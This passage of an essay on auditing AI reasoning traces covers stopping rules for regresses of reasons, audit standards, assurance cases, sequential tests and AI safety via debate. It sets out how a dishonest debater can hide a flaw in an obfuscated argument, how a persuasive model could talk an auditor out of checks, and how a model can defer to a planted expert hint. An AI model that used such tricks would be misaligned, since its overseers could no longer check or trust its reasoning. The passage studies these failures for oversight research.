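Podlaskowski and Smith had already considered this last reply. They argue that if the distant propositions needn't be available to anyone, they aren't reasons, so the result is no longer infinitism. It shows only that a claim can have a definite probability without a ground. This seems correct if infinitism is Klein's view, which requires an endless series of available reasons. An auditor can use the stopping rule anyway, because it works the same way for finite chains.

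Carl's difficulty matters to anyone who automates the rule. A program could extract the claims from a trace, attach an α and a β to each link, and report that P(q) is between 0.893 and 0.901. The report would look just as precise if the program had paired "the strength tests were sound" with the numbers for a different claim.

### Where do α and β come from?

Atkinson and Peijnenburg's main example is a bacterium called Barbara, who may have inherited a trait from her mother. Suppose experiments show that a bacterium has the trait with probability 0.99 if her mother had it and 0.02 if her mother lacked it. The formula then gives Barbara a 2/3 probability of having the trait, whatever her remote ancestors were like. They contrast this with a fairy tale about an inherited power to turn princes into frogs. The tale could use the same numbers and mathematics, but nobody has observed such inheritance.

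They use this to answer the objection that if one endless chain can support a claim, another can support its denial. Once observation fixes the αs and βs, P(q) is fixed too, and the probability of the denial is 1 − P(q), so the two can't both be above one half. The reply works only because the numbers come from observation, since someone free to invent them could build a chain for each side.

Rescher objects that we can't start from conditional probabilities. By the usual definition, α is the probability that q and A₁ are both true divided by the probability that A₁ is true, so we would have to know P(A₁) already. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that several philosophers, including Karl Popper, treat conditional probabilities as basic instead. In practice, an inspector can also estimate α by counting how many bridges with accurate reports held their rated load, without knowing how likely it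 is that this particular report is accurate.

Such counts are possible for reasoning traces when someone has checked both the steps and the answers. On the hardest problems that Puduppully and colleagues set, 1,626 of the 1,735 valid traces had a correct answer, as did 750 of the 2,361 invalid ones. For the single link between "the trace is valid" and "the answer is correct", α is therefore about 0.94 and β about 0.32. An auditor who hasn't checked a trace knows only that the probability of a correct answer lies between these two figures. The numbers apply to one small model and one kind of problem, and another model could have a very different β.

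Nobody has comparable counts for the haulier's chain, so its α and β would be estimates. Suppose that in the loose chain α is between 0.94 and 0.96, and β is between 0.40 and 0.50. Even with an endless chain, P(q) could then be anywhere from about 0.87 to 0.93. After four links, the unknown ground adds about the same amount of uncertainty, so there is little point in asking for many more reasons.

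Tight chains are much more sensitive to such errors. If α is between 0.985 and 0.995, and β between 0.03 and 0.05, the limit could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.91. Tracing ninety links would hardly be worthwhile unless the auditor knew α and β far more accurately.

The auditor can also ask why anyone should accept that α is 0.95, and this starts another regress. Richard Fumerton complained that if we need reasons for believing both A₁ and the link between A₁ and q, the regresses end up "mushrooming out" in infinitely many directions. Suppose that B is "the engineer used the current safety standard", a reason for trusting the link between the report and the bridge. The law of total probability then applies to α itself:

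α = P(q | A₁ and B) × P(B | A₁) + P(q | A₁ and not B) × P(not B | A₁)

Here the bar means "given". A similar formula holds for β, and the auditor can question every new number in both of them.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that adding B in this way gives an equation of the same form as the one for a claim that rests on two reasons. They also prove that foundations can fade in a branching network. The proof assumes that the two reasons at each point are independent, that they are equally probable, that the conditional probabilities are the same at every level, and that a claim is more probable when both its reasons are true than when neither is. The equation is a version of the one that generates the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. For networks that don't meet the first three assumptions, they report strong indications of similar results but no general proof.

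This shows that branching need not make the probability of q indeterminate, but the audit can still be long. If every claim has two reasons, seven levels contain 254 reasons. The proof also starts from conditional probabilities that somebody has to supply. The haulier can estimate α from records of other bridges instead of guessing, and can then ask how reliable those records are, but any figure for P(q) will depend on some numbers that the haulier hasn't questioned.

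## When may an auditor stop asking for reasons?

Some claims in the haulier's audit will go unquestioned, so the haulier needs a rule for choosing them. Without one, the audit ends when patience runs out, and what gets checked depends on the order of the questions. Peijnenburg and Atkinson would stop once further reasons can barely change the probability of the claim. But their rule needs a conditional probability for every link in the chain, which most auditors don't have.

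### Stopping when nobody has a good objection

Klein holds that context determines how many reasons are enough, and in *Infinitism* he hints at how. A further question is necessary if someone has raised a legitimate challenge and understood it. It is frivolous if investigating it would add only a minuscule amount of warrant. Klein says that this needs careful elaboration, which he hasn't provided. Rescher would also stop at a reason that is plain enough in context.

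An auditor often can't tell whether a question is frivolous before hearing the answer. Asking when the road authority put up the sign by the bridge may seem pointless, but it matters if the sign is 20 years old and the authority has since lowered the limit.

Other philosophers put some of the burden on the person asking. David Annis argued in 1978 that someone is justified in a belief if she can meet the objections of the people whose standards apply to the question. An ordinary person can defend the claim that a virus causes polio by recalling a newspaper report, but a medical student in an examination needs a better answer. Annis also required the objections to express real doubts, so nobody has to rule out every bare possibility.

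Michael Williams calls this approach "default and challenge" and compares it to a court that presumes innocence. A claim stands until someone gives a specific reason to doubt it, and asking "how do you know?" doesn't count as one. An auditor who followed Williams would list the objections that somebody has grounds for, answer each one, and then stop. The haulier could accept the 40 on the sign unless, say, the first digit was blurred.

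Michael Rescorla disagrees in *Epistemic and dialectical regress*. He thinks a speaker should defend anything she asserts if someone challenges it, even if the challenger gives no reason. But he denies that she lacks justification just because she can't satisfy a questioner who never stops asking. If he is right, an auditor must decide separately when to end the conversation and whether to accept the answer.

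The challenge rule works badly when the people who could object have missed the problem. The jury that unanimously accepted the faulty analysis of null characters had no objections left, so the rule entitled it to stop. Leite's *A Localist Solution to the Regress of Epistemic Justification* sets a stricter condition, under which a person may rely only on considerations that she correctly thinks there is no reason to doubt. The jury failed this condition but had no way of knowing it.

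A persuasive model makes this worse, because it can produce arguments about which challenges are legitimate. Suppose the haulier's model writes that the sign is official, so the haulier needn't phone the road authority. That may be true, but if the haulier accepts it, the model's output has influenced how closely anyone examines its answer.

The audit would be safer if the auditor wrote down the challenges before reading the trace, and if someone who hasn't read the model's replies decided which ones to drop. The model could still help answer a challenge by naming something the auditor can check elsewhere, such as the reference number of an inspection report. Deciding without the model's replies will sometimes waste time, since the model may be right that a challenge is frivolous.

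### When another check costs more than it is worth

Even a legitimate challenge can take more resources to pursue than it is worth. *Inquiry under bounds*, a series of philosophy blog posts about thinkers with limited resources, argues that a good theory of inquiry must be sensitive to trade-offs and to stakes. Other things being equal, important questions deserve slower thought than minor ones. An auditor can apply this simply by making another check only if it would, on average, save more resources than it uses.

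Suppose there is a 2% chance that the bridge can't take the truck. The haulier could avoid the bridge by taking a detour that costs £200. A phone call to the road authority costs £50 in staff time. It reveals the problem at 90% of unsuitable bridges and never raises a false alarm. The table shows the average cost with and without the call, leaving out the £50:

| Loss if the truck crosses an unsuitable bridge | Best choice without the call | Cost without the call | Cost with the call | Saving |
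|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | Cross | £20 | £5.60 | £14.40 |
| £20,000 | Detour | £200 | £43.60 | £156.40 |
| £2,000,000 | Detour | £200 | £200 | £0 |

The first row might describe a limit that protects only the road surface, where the worst outcome is a fine. The call reveals a problem 1.8% of the time, and the truck then takes the £200 detour. It misses a problem 0.2% of the time, and the haulier pays the £1,000 fine. The average cost is 0.018 × £200 + 0.002 × £1,000 = £5.60. The call saves less than its price, so the haulier should stop asking and cross. With £20,000 at stake, the call is well worth making.

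If the bridge might collapse, with a loss of £2 million, the call is worth nothing, because the haulier should take the detour whatever the authority says. A reassuring answer lowers the chance of a problem from 2% to about 0.2%, but a 0.2% chance of losing £2 million is still an expected loss of about £4,000, which is 20 times the cost of the detour. Higher stakes can therefore be a reason to stop relying on the claim rather than check it again.

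This example also shows how the rule can fail. Suppose the haulier could make three independent checks, each costing £50 and each revealing 90% of problems. Together they would miss one problem in 1,000. Crossing after three good results would then be reasonable, and the average cost would fall from £200 to about £44. The three checks save £156 and cost at most £150, so they are just worth making. But the first check is worthless by itself, and so are the first two together, so an auditor who considers only the next check will never start. The auditor should compare whole sets of checks and make sure that the checks are independent, since three calls to clerks reading the same file would count as one.

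The calculation also depends on the 2% figure. If the model supplied it, the model has again influenced how closely the haulier checks its answer. The haulier may also leave out losses to other people, such as anyone under the bridge.

### What financial auditors count as enough

Accountants have long dealt with this problem, since nobody can trace every entry in a large company's accounts back to its origin. Their main rules are in the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200*, which requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The Australian version, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025), has the same core definitions.

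A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. A similar test applies to the bridge example. If the load is really 25 tonnes and not 24, the total is 37, the truck is still under the limit, and the error isn't material. But if the model has also understated the weight of the empty truck by 4 tonnes, the total is 41, which is over the limit. Neither error would change the answer by itself, so an auditor who dismissed them one at a time would approve a truck that is too heavy.

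To judge whether an error is material, an auditor has to know what the user will do with the answer. Someone who needs the truck's exact weight to book a ferry might care about the extra tonne. A company that audits a model's answers for thousands of customers may not know which errors matter to them.

The auditor must also have "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is relevant and reliable. Riskier accounts need more evidence, and better evidence reduces the amount needed, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. If the same model restated the 40-tonne figure a hundred times, the auditor might have plenty of evidence that isn't appropriate.

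Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor reaches it by reducing "audit risk", the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated, to an acceptably low level. Some auditors use a mathematical model for this, usually in the form:

audit risk = risk of a material misstatement × risk that the checks miss it

Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a material error and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 1%. The checks may then miss at most 5% of the errors. If only 2% of the answers contain a material error, the checks may miss up to half.

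This definition leaves out the opposite mistake, objecting to accounts that are fine, which the standard treats as ordinarily insignificant. An auditor of reasoning traces can't ignore that mistake. For example, the logic checker built by Feng and colleagues rejected many traces whose answers were correct.

The standard comes close to Williams on where to stop tracing documents. Auditors may accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise, and they must investigate any doubt about a document's reliability. They may consider their past experience of the managers' honesty, but it doesn't entitle them to accept weak evidence. The difficulty or expense of a check alone doesn't entitle them to do so either, if there is no other way to get the evidence. The standard is therefore stricter than the cost rule, which would let the haulier in the first row of the table cross on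 weak evidence.

Accepting records by default is less suitable when a language model has supplied them. Forging an inspection report used to take some effort, but a model can invent one in seconds without anyone intending to deceive. An auditor should therefore get such documents from the road authority, not from the model's answer. In August the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) proposed changes to its standards on evidence, partly in response to new technology. It chose general principles over rules for particular technologies and asked for comments by 15 December, so the changes are not yet final.

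Financial auditors can also stop without reaching a verdict. Under the standard, auditors work on the premise that managers have accepted responsibility for giving them all relevant information and unrestricted access to staff. If auditors can't obtain reasonable assurance and a qualified opinion isn't enough, they must decline to give an opinion or, where the law allows, withdraw. Someone who can read only a provider's summary of a model's reasoning will often be in this position, and may legitimately end the audit by reporting that they can't tell whether the trace supports its answer.

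### Doubts in a safety case

Engineers who certify aircraft must show that catastrophic failures will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, so they need other grounds for confidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for assembling those grounds into an "assurance case", a structured argument that a system is safe.

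The argument starts from a claim about the whole system and works down through smaller claims. A branch may end in evidence, a labelled assumption, a reference to a separate case, or a doubt the developers have decided to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what somebody measured from what that measurement is useful for. For example, someone has to justify the step from the observation "the driver read 40 on the sign" to the useful claim "the bridge can carry 40 tonnes".

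Developers and assessors may stop when the case is "indefeasible", meaning they have considered all credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, and the argument then no longer counts as sound until someone deals with it. Suppose a colleague of the haulier wonders whether the bridge has a separate limit for each axle. The haulier investigates, and there are three possible outcomes:

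- The bridge has such a limit and the rear axle exceeds it. The doubt is a genuine defeater, so the haulier must move some of the load or change the route.
- The road authority's rules contain no such limit. The haulier has refuted the doubt but keeps it on file with the answer, in case someone else raises it.
- The haulier can't find out, but can show that the risk is small enough to accept. It becomes a "residual doubt".

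Bloomfield and Rushby, unlike Williams, let people raise a doubt before they can give a reason for it. This makes it harder for a persuasive model to get a challenge dismissed before anyone looks into it. But it also lets a stubborn objector delay a sound argument with one empty doubt after another.

People can also doubt the answer to a doubt. Aikin discusses Trudy Govier's objection that a duty to answer objections leads to a regress of its own. The option of accepting residual doubts prevents this in Assurance 2.0, but only if there are limits on what people can accept. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the risks into four levels:

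| Level | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt is a serious concern | No |
| Minor | One is acceptable, but many together might not be | Only if the group is manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor risks whose number and combined severity are acceptable | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together are acceptable | Yes |

They write that, for minor risks, "10 might be OK, but not 100". An auditor therefore has to count the unchecked assumptions in a trace, because 100 small ones may be unacceptable together even if each looks harmless.

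Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against using a probability to decide when an argument is finished. In their simplest calculation, confidence in the main claim is the product of the confidence in each piece of evidence and each assumption. With five of these at 0.98 each, the result is about 0.90. Deleting two raises it to 0.94, although the argument has lost support. They therefore check first that the reasoning has no gaps, and calculate probabilities only for arguments that pass.

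The method can't reveal a doubt that nobody has thought of. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, acknowledge that human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Developers can reduce this danger by deliberately looking for doubts about their own case, but they may still miss some. The method also assumes a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Engineers may have this for flight-control software, but nobody has it for a large language model. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with AI separately.

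### Recording what nobody checked

In November 2026 Li and colleagues proposed a standard record for claims about the oversight of reasoning traces. It states which property the auditor is claiming, such as faithfulness, and what material the auditor examined. It then lists the links that the claim depends on, in the chain from the model to its trace, its answer and finally the monitor that judges them. Each link gets one of three labels:

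- Supported: someone tested the link and the evidence supports it.
- Unsupported: someone tested it and the evidence doesn't support it, perhaps because the result was inconclusive.
- Assumed: nobody tested it. The auditor must say how someone could.

A conclusion is "licensed" if all the links it needs are supported, and "not licensed" if any is unsupported. It is "conditionally licensed" if at least one link is assumed and none is unsupported.

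In their worked example, a hypothetical university wants to know whether a tutoring assistant defers to authority. The evidence comes from an experiment in which they gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions. In one version of each question, an expert such as a Stanford professor endorsed a wrong answer. The model chose that answer 112 times, including 48 times when it had been right without the hint. GPT-5.4 then judged 22 selected cases and correctly identified which answers the hint had changed.

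The university may therefore use GPT-5.4 to flag such answers in similar cases. It may only conditionally treat the answers as based on the stated reasoning, since nobody tested that link. It may not present the traces to students as accounts of how the model reached its answers. Traces in the selected cases mentioned the expert 73% of the time, but the researchers' tests of the model's internal activity didn't establish that these mentions reflected how the hint worked.

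Even the supported link is weaker than it seems, because the experiment doesn't show that reading the trace helped. GPT-5.4 had the answer key, and simply comparing the model's answer with the key would also have given 22 correct verdicts out of 22.

The record covers the links between the model and the monitor, so the haulier would have to add lines for the facts about the bridge. It might then look like this, with a further column for events that would reopen the audit:

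| Link | Evidence, or how to get it | Label | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loaded truck weighs 36 tonnes | This morning's weighbridge ticket | Supported | Someone adds to the load |
| The sign reads 40 | The driver read it at the bridge | Supported | Another sign gives a lower limit |
| The bridge can carry what the sign allows | Ask the road authority for its latest inspection report | Assumed | A flood, a collision or a new inspection |
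| Any truck under the limit may cross | Look up the rules on axles and spacing | Assumed | A second truck is on the bridge |
| The model's answer depends on the weights | It changed to no when the load was 34 tonnes | Supported | The provider replaces the model |
| The summary reflects how the model reached its answer | A researcher with access to the model's internal activity could test this | Assumed | The model gives the same reasons for the opposite answer |

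The decision to cross depends on the first four lines, so it is conditionally licensed. The last two lines are about the model, and the haulier doesn't need them to know whether the bridge will hold. They would matter to someone who wanted to rely on the model for other trucks or explain its answer to an accident inquiry.

After a verdict of "conditionally licensed," whether the driver should go still depends on the stakes. If a mistake would cost only a small fine, the haulier might accept the two assumptions and let the truck cross. If the bridge might collapse, the driver should wait for the inspection report or take the detour.

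The labels also give an auditor who wants a favourable verdict an incentive not to test. Because nobody has tested the last line, the claim that the summary explains the model's answer is conditionally licensed. If a researcher tested that line and got an inconclusive result, its label would change to "unsupported" and the claim would no longer be licensed. Li and colleagues' requirement to say how each assumed link could be tested at least makes the omission visible. Requiring a reason for not doing the test would also help.

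Financial auditors already have rules for revisiting earlier conclusions. IFAC lets them reuse evidence from a previous audit only after determining whether anything has changed that may affect its relevance. IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a "stand-back" requirement that auditors consider, before they finish, whether their assessment of fraud risks is still appropriate and whether they have sufficient evidence.

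The haulier could do the same by reading down the last column before each crossing. If the truck returns next week with a new load, it needs a new weighbridge ticket, but the driver needn't ask the road authority for another report unless something has happened to the bridge. A colleague who has seen a sign reading 30 at the other end of the bridge has given a reason to reopen the audit, but one who only asks "but how do you know?" has not.

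## What if there are too many steps to check them all?

The haulier's record had six lines, which one person could check in a morning. But most claims rest on several premises, and each premise may rest on several more. If each claim rests on three premises, tracing them five levels down gives 364 claims, including the original, and 243 of these are end points. At ten minutes a claim, checking them all would take about 60 hours, compared with one hour for a single chain of six claims.

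Branching is therefore a separate limit from depth. Under Peijnenburg and Atkinson's rule, an auditor might have to go two levels further, which would add two claims to the chain but 2,916 to the tree. The auditor also can't always get the whole tree in writing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for a model may be far too long for it to write out in a form that people can judge.

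### Checking steps at random

The simplest response is to check a random sample of steps, which works well for finding common flaws but poorly for rare ones. Suppose a trace has 100 steps and one is flawed. An auditor who checks 20 of them will miss the flaw 80% of the time, and would have to check 95 for a 95% chance of finding it. If ten steps are flawed, a sample of 20 misses all of them only about 10% of the time.

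How much a rare flaw matters depends on how the steps support the conclusion. A deduction needs all its premises to be true. If the stated load of the truck is wrong, a correct rating and correct arithmetic won't show that the crossing is safe.

A conclusion based on many pieces of evidence can hold even if a few of them are wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a model that defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the model claims that 66 of them do. For it to be wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad, so a paper picked at random from them has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being bad. An auditor who checks ten at random would then have at most about a 4% chance of missing every bad one. But if the model claims that only 50 of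 the 99 papers support the assumption, a single bad one overturns the majority, and a random pick may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

Li, Xun and colleagues measure this difference with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from computer science written ρ (rho). If a conclusion is false, at least one of the premises offered for it must be false. An auditor who picks one premise at random, using the best possible probabilities for selecting each premise, then has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. The value of ρ is 100 for a deduction that needs all of its 100 premises, about 4 for the 66 papers and 50 for the bare majority.

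The 66 papers are much less robust if they all analysed the same data set, because one error in the data could make all of them wrong.

Random checking assumes that the auditor can recognise a flaw in a sampled step without checking everything behind it, and that the list of steps is complete. No sample of the bridge trace's steps could have included its unstated rule.

### Testing traces until the evidence is clear

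A company that uses thousands of traces may care more about how often they contain flaws than about any one trace. It could check a fixed number and count the flawed ones, but if the first few are all flawed, there is little point in checking the rest. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a way to decide after each observation whether to stop.

Suppose the company wants to know whether 1% or 5% of its traces are flawed, and will accept a 5% chance of error in each direction. It keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. After each trace, it multiplies the ratio by

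(probability of this result if the rate is 5%) / (probability of this result if the rate is 1%)

A flawed trace multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.01, or 5. A clean one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If α is the acceptable chance of wrongly rejecting the 1% rate, and β the chance of wrongly accepting it, Wald's limits are:

- Reject the 1% rate when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 0.95/0.05, or 19.
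- Accept it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), which is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

Between these limits, the company checks another trace. Two flawed traces at the start bring the ratio to 25, so the company rejects the 1% rate at once. It takes 72 clean traces in a row to accept it, and each flawed trace adds about 39 to the number of clean ones needed:

| Flawed traces so far | Reject the 1% rate if clean traces number | Accept it once clean traces number |
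|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 72 |
| 1 | Never | 111 |
| 2 | 6 or fewer | 150 |
| 3 | 45 or fewer | 189 |

A test with a fixed sample needs 181 traces for the same error rates. Wald's test needs about 107 on average if the true rate is 1% and about 64 if it is 5%, by his approximate formulas. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. If the true rate is about 2.5%, Wald's test is roughly as likely to accept the 1% rate as to reject it.

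Wald's test still requires the company to continue until the ratio reaches a limit. Statisticians have since developed tests that remain valid whenever someone stops, and a gambling example shows how they work. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each trace at odds that would be fair if the flaw rate were 1%. Each flawed trace multiplies her money by 5 and each clean one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, just as in Wald's ratio. If the rate really is 1%, she neither gains nor loses on average, since 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1. Her chance of ever having at least £20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939.

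An auditor can therefore look at the ratio after every trace and reject the 1% rate if the ratio ever reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. She can stop early if the budget runs out or check more traces if the first batch is inconclusive, either of which would invalidate an ordinary fixed-sample test.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the steps of a single trace. A verifier scores each step as the model works, so that the auditor can stop the model early if it is heading for a wrong answer. After each step, the program estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed trace than in a successful one, and it raises an alarm if this ratio gets too high.

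The program learns the ratio from examples, so it can't rely on Ville's limit, which assumes the exact probabilities are known. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set aside traces whose outcomes they know, record the highest ratio each successful trace reached, and set the alarm threshold near the top of those ratios. To keep false alarms to 5% with their recommended settings, they need at least 116 successful traces. With fewer, the program never raises an alarm.

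They tested the method on six sets of questions. On one, which requires combining facts from several documents, they set the limit on false alarms at 40%:

| Method | Failed traces caught | Successful traces wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores alone | 84% | 60% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

The method's guarantee held, although few users would want to stop 31% of successful traces. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a weak verifier could miss most failures without violating it. The test also counts a trace as successful if its final answer is correct, so it doesn't measure whether the reasoning was valid.

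Every sequential test depends on the accuracy of its labels. If the company's checker finds only half of the flawed traces, a true flaw rate of 5% looks like 2.5%. If it missed flawed traces as often as the jury of OpenAI models missed incorrect analyses, rejecting only 4 of 34, a true rate of 8.5% would look like 1%. Checking more traces would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure. Even a correct figure is an average, so the haulier can't use it to determine whether the particular trace behind the answer that the truck may cross is flawed.

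### Following one path down

An auditor could use another model to find the weak points in a single trace. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue before a human judge. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

In the bridge example, the challenger might attack the 40-tonne rating as the weakest premise. The defender replies that the figure comes from the haulier's photograph of the sign. The challenger says the first digit in the photograph is blurred, and the judge looks at it. Nobody has to discuss the truck's weight or the arithmetic. In a tree with five levels, the challenger makes five such choices to get from the answer to one of the 243 end points.

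Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers to show how much work this can save. Suppose the defender says there are 78,498 primes below one million, of which 41,538 are below half a million. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The challenger picks a half with a wrong count, the defender splits it in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat this until only one number is left, after about 20 rounds. The judge checks whether that number is prime and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

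The full reason for the answer is the tree, but the judge sees only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to a novice watching two experts play Go. She can't judge the moves, but she can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. They also prove that with perfect play and a judge limited to fairly quick calculations, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

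A debate ends when one side resigns because it thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", one debater recommends Bali for a holiday, and the judge might agree until the opponent says the passport won't arrive in time. The first debater then points out that there is a two-week express service. If neither debater knows about the bridge's axle limit, the debate can end without anyone mentioning it.

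Checking a single path gives good evidence only if the challenger would have found a weak branch if one existed. Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say experiments must settle whether this is true.

### Flaws that neither side can find

People who tried debating soon found a way around it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

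Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number X and say that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the search range. The prime-counting debate avoided this difficulty only because Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

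Barnes and Christiano don't think that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factors are so hard to find. They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that neither side can check. Then argue:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, F is true.

In standard logic, exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first statement is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. For the bridge, A might be "the road authority replaced the sign in an even-numbered year", though a skilled debater would choose something that sounds more relevant. The debater can then defend each statement in the same way, with a new unknown. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, one of which is false, and neither side can do better than guess which.

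An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters. In both cases the judge sees much the same thing: a complicated argument whose steps nearly always pass a check, and an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build such misleading arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They concluded that we can trust only arguments whose flaws we could find by following branches at random. Such an argument must be either small or robust enough that its conclusion fails only if it has many flaws.

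### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the challenger doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probabilities of the possible combinations of true and false claims. The prover then picks one of the claims and labels the estimator's probability for it too high or too low. If the label is right, the prover's reward increases with the size of the estimator's error. The debate continues from that claim, and a human judges the last one.

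Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four, one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator can predict that exactly one is false and give each a 75% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with rejecting the original claim, and the prover can't reliably point to an error in them. With 1,024 claims, each would get a probability of 1,023/1,024. Whichever one the prover picks will almost certainly be true, but its estimate will then be off by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the prover gets almost no reward.

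The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- An honest prover can split the question into claims that it can answer correctly.
- The split is stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of coming out wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of coming out wrong.
- The human judges the last claim correctly.
- Training leads the estimator to respond well to whatever strategy the prover adopts.

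With d levels, an honest prover can then expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. A prover that is right only a fraction c of the time can expect at most about c/ρᵈ⁺¹, so honesty brings a higher expected reward. The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover if each claim splits into a few parts, but each extra part multiplies the estimator's work by roughly eight.

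These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If a prover knows a valid proof but can't split it in a stable way, it will lose. This is a safe way to fail, but it excludes many of the deductions that an auditor might want to check. (In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected definition of stability, because an error in the earlier one had affected their main theorem.)

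In October 2026 Li, Xun and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The challenger first calculates ρ for the defender's argument and wins immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, it picks a premise at random, using the probabilities that give at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false one. The challenger needs to understand how the premises support the claim but doesn't need to know which premise is false.

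If the original claim is false, each debate catches the defender with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. This holds for every question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The table shows how many debates it takes, at most, to expect one catch in a tree with five levels:

| How the premises support each claim | ρ | End points | Debates per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
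| All 3 must be true | 3 | 243 | 243 |
| A majority of 99 must be true, and the defender says 66 are | About 4 | 9.5 billion | About 1,000 |
| A majority of 99 must be true, and the defender says 50 are | 50 | 9.5 billion | 312.5 million |

The protocol greatly reduces the number of checks for the robust body of evidence, but it saves none for the deduction with three premises, where the auditor might as well check all 243 end points. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and getting answers. Their protocol is a well-designed form of random checking, which supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion about the kinds of argument we can trust.

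### Debates between real models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. Neither learned its role reliably. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original one, and in a sample debate the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the rewards and the way models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But their main model had only a billion parameters, their debates were shallow, and they never tested hidden flaws, so their results are weak evidence about how well much larger models would do.

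Stronger models do better in a simpler format. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model propose a solution and a critic decide whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer raised the judge's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points on logic puzzles, with Gemini 3.1 Pro arguing and Gemini 3 Flash judging, and by 7.6 points on programming problems, with a pair of Qwen models. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, showed no reliable improvement.

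The back-and-forth contributed very little: when the researchers removed the rebuttals, the Gemini judge's score fell only from 0.906 to 0.896 out of 1. Much of the benefit seems to come from the judge deferring to a better-informed critic. In the stronger Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, although the critic's mistakes were probably on harder questions. Elasky and colleagues provide good evidence for getting a second opinion, but they didn't test whether a judge can use a debate to trace many levels of reasons to the one bad premise.

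The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that human judges may benefit more from debate than weaker AI models do. In one of the paper's set-ups, two debaters argued for opposing statements over three rounds and could not concede under the rules.

All these forms of debate need a judge who can decide whether the last claim is true. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the debaters never reveal the coin. A debate about the bridge could end at the photograph of the sign, which the judge can see. If it ends at "the laboratory calibrated its machine in March" and neither model can produce the certificate, the judge can only decide which model sounds more convincing.

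## Is a stopping point a foundation after all?

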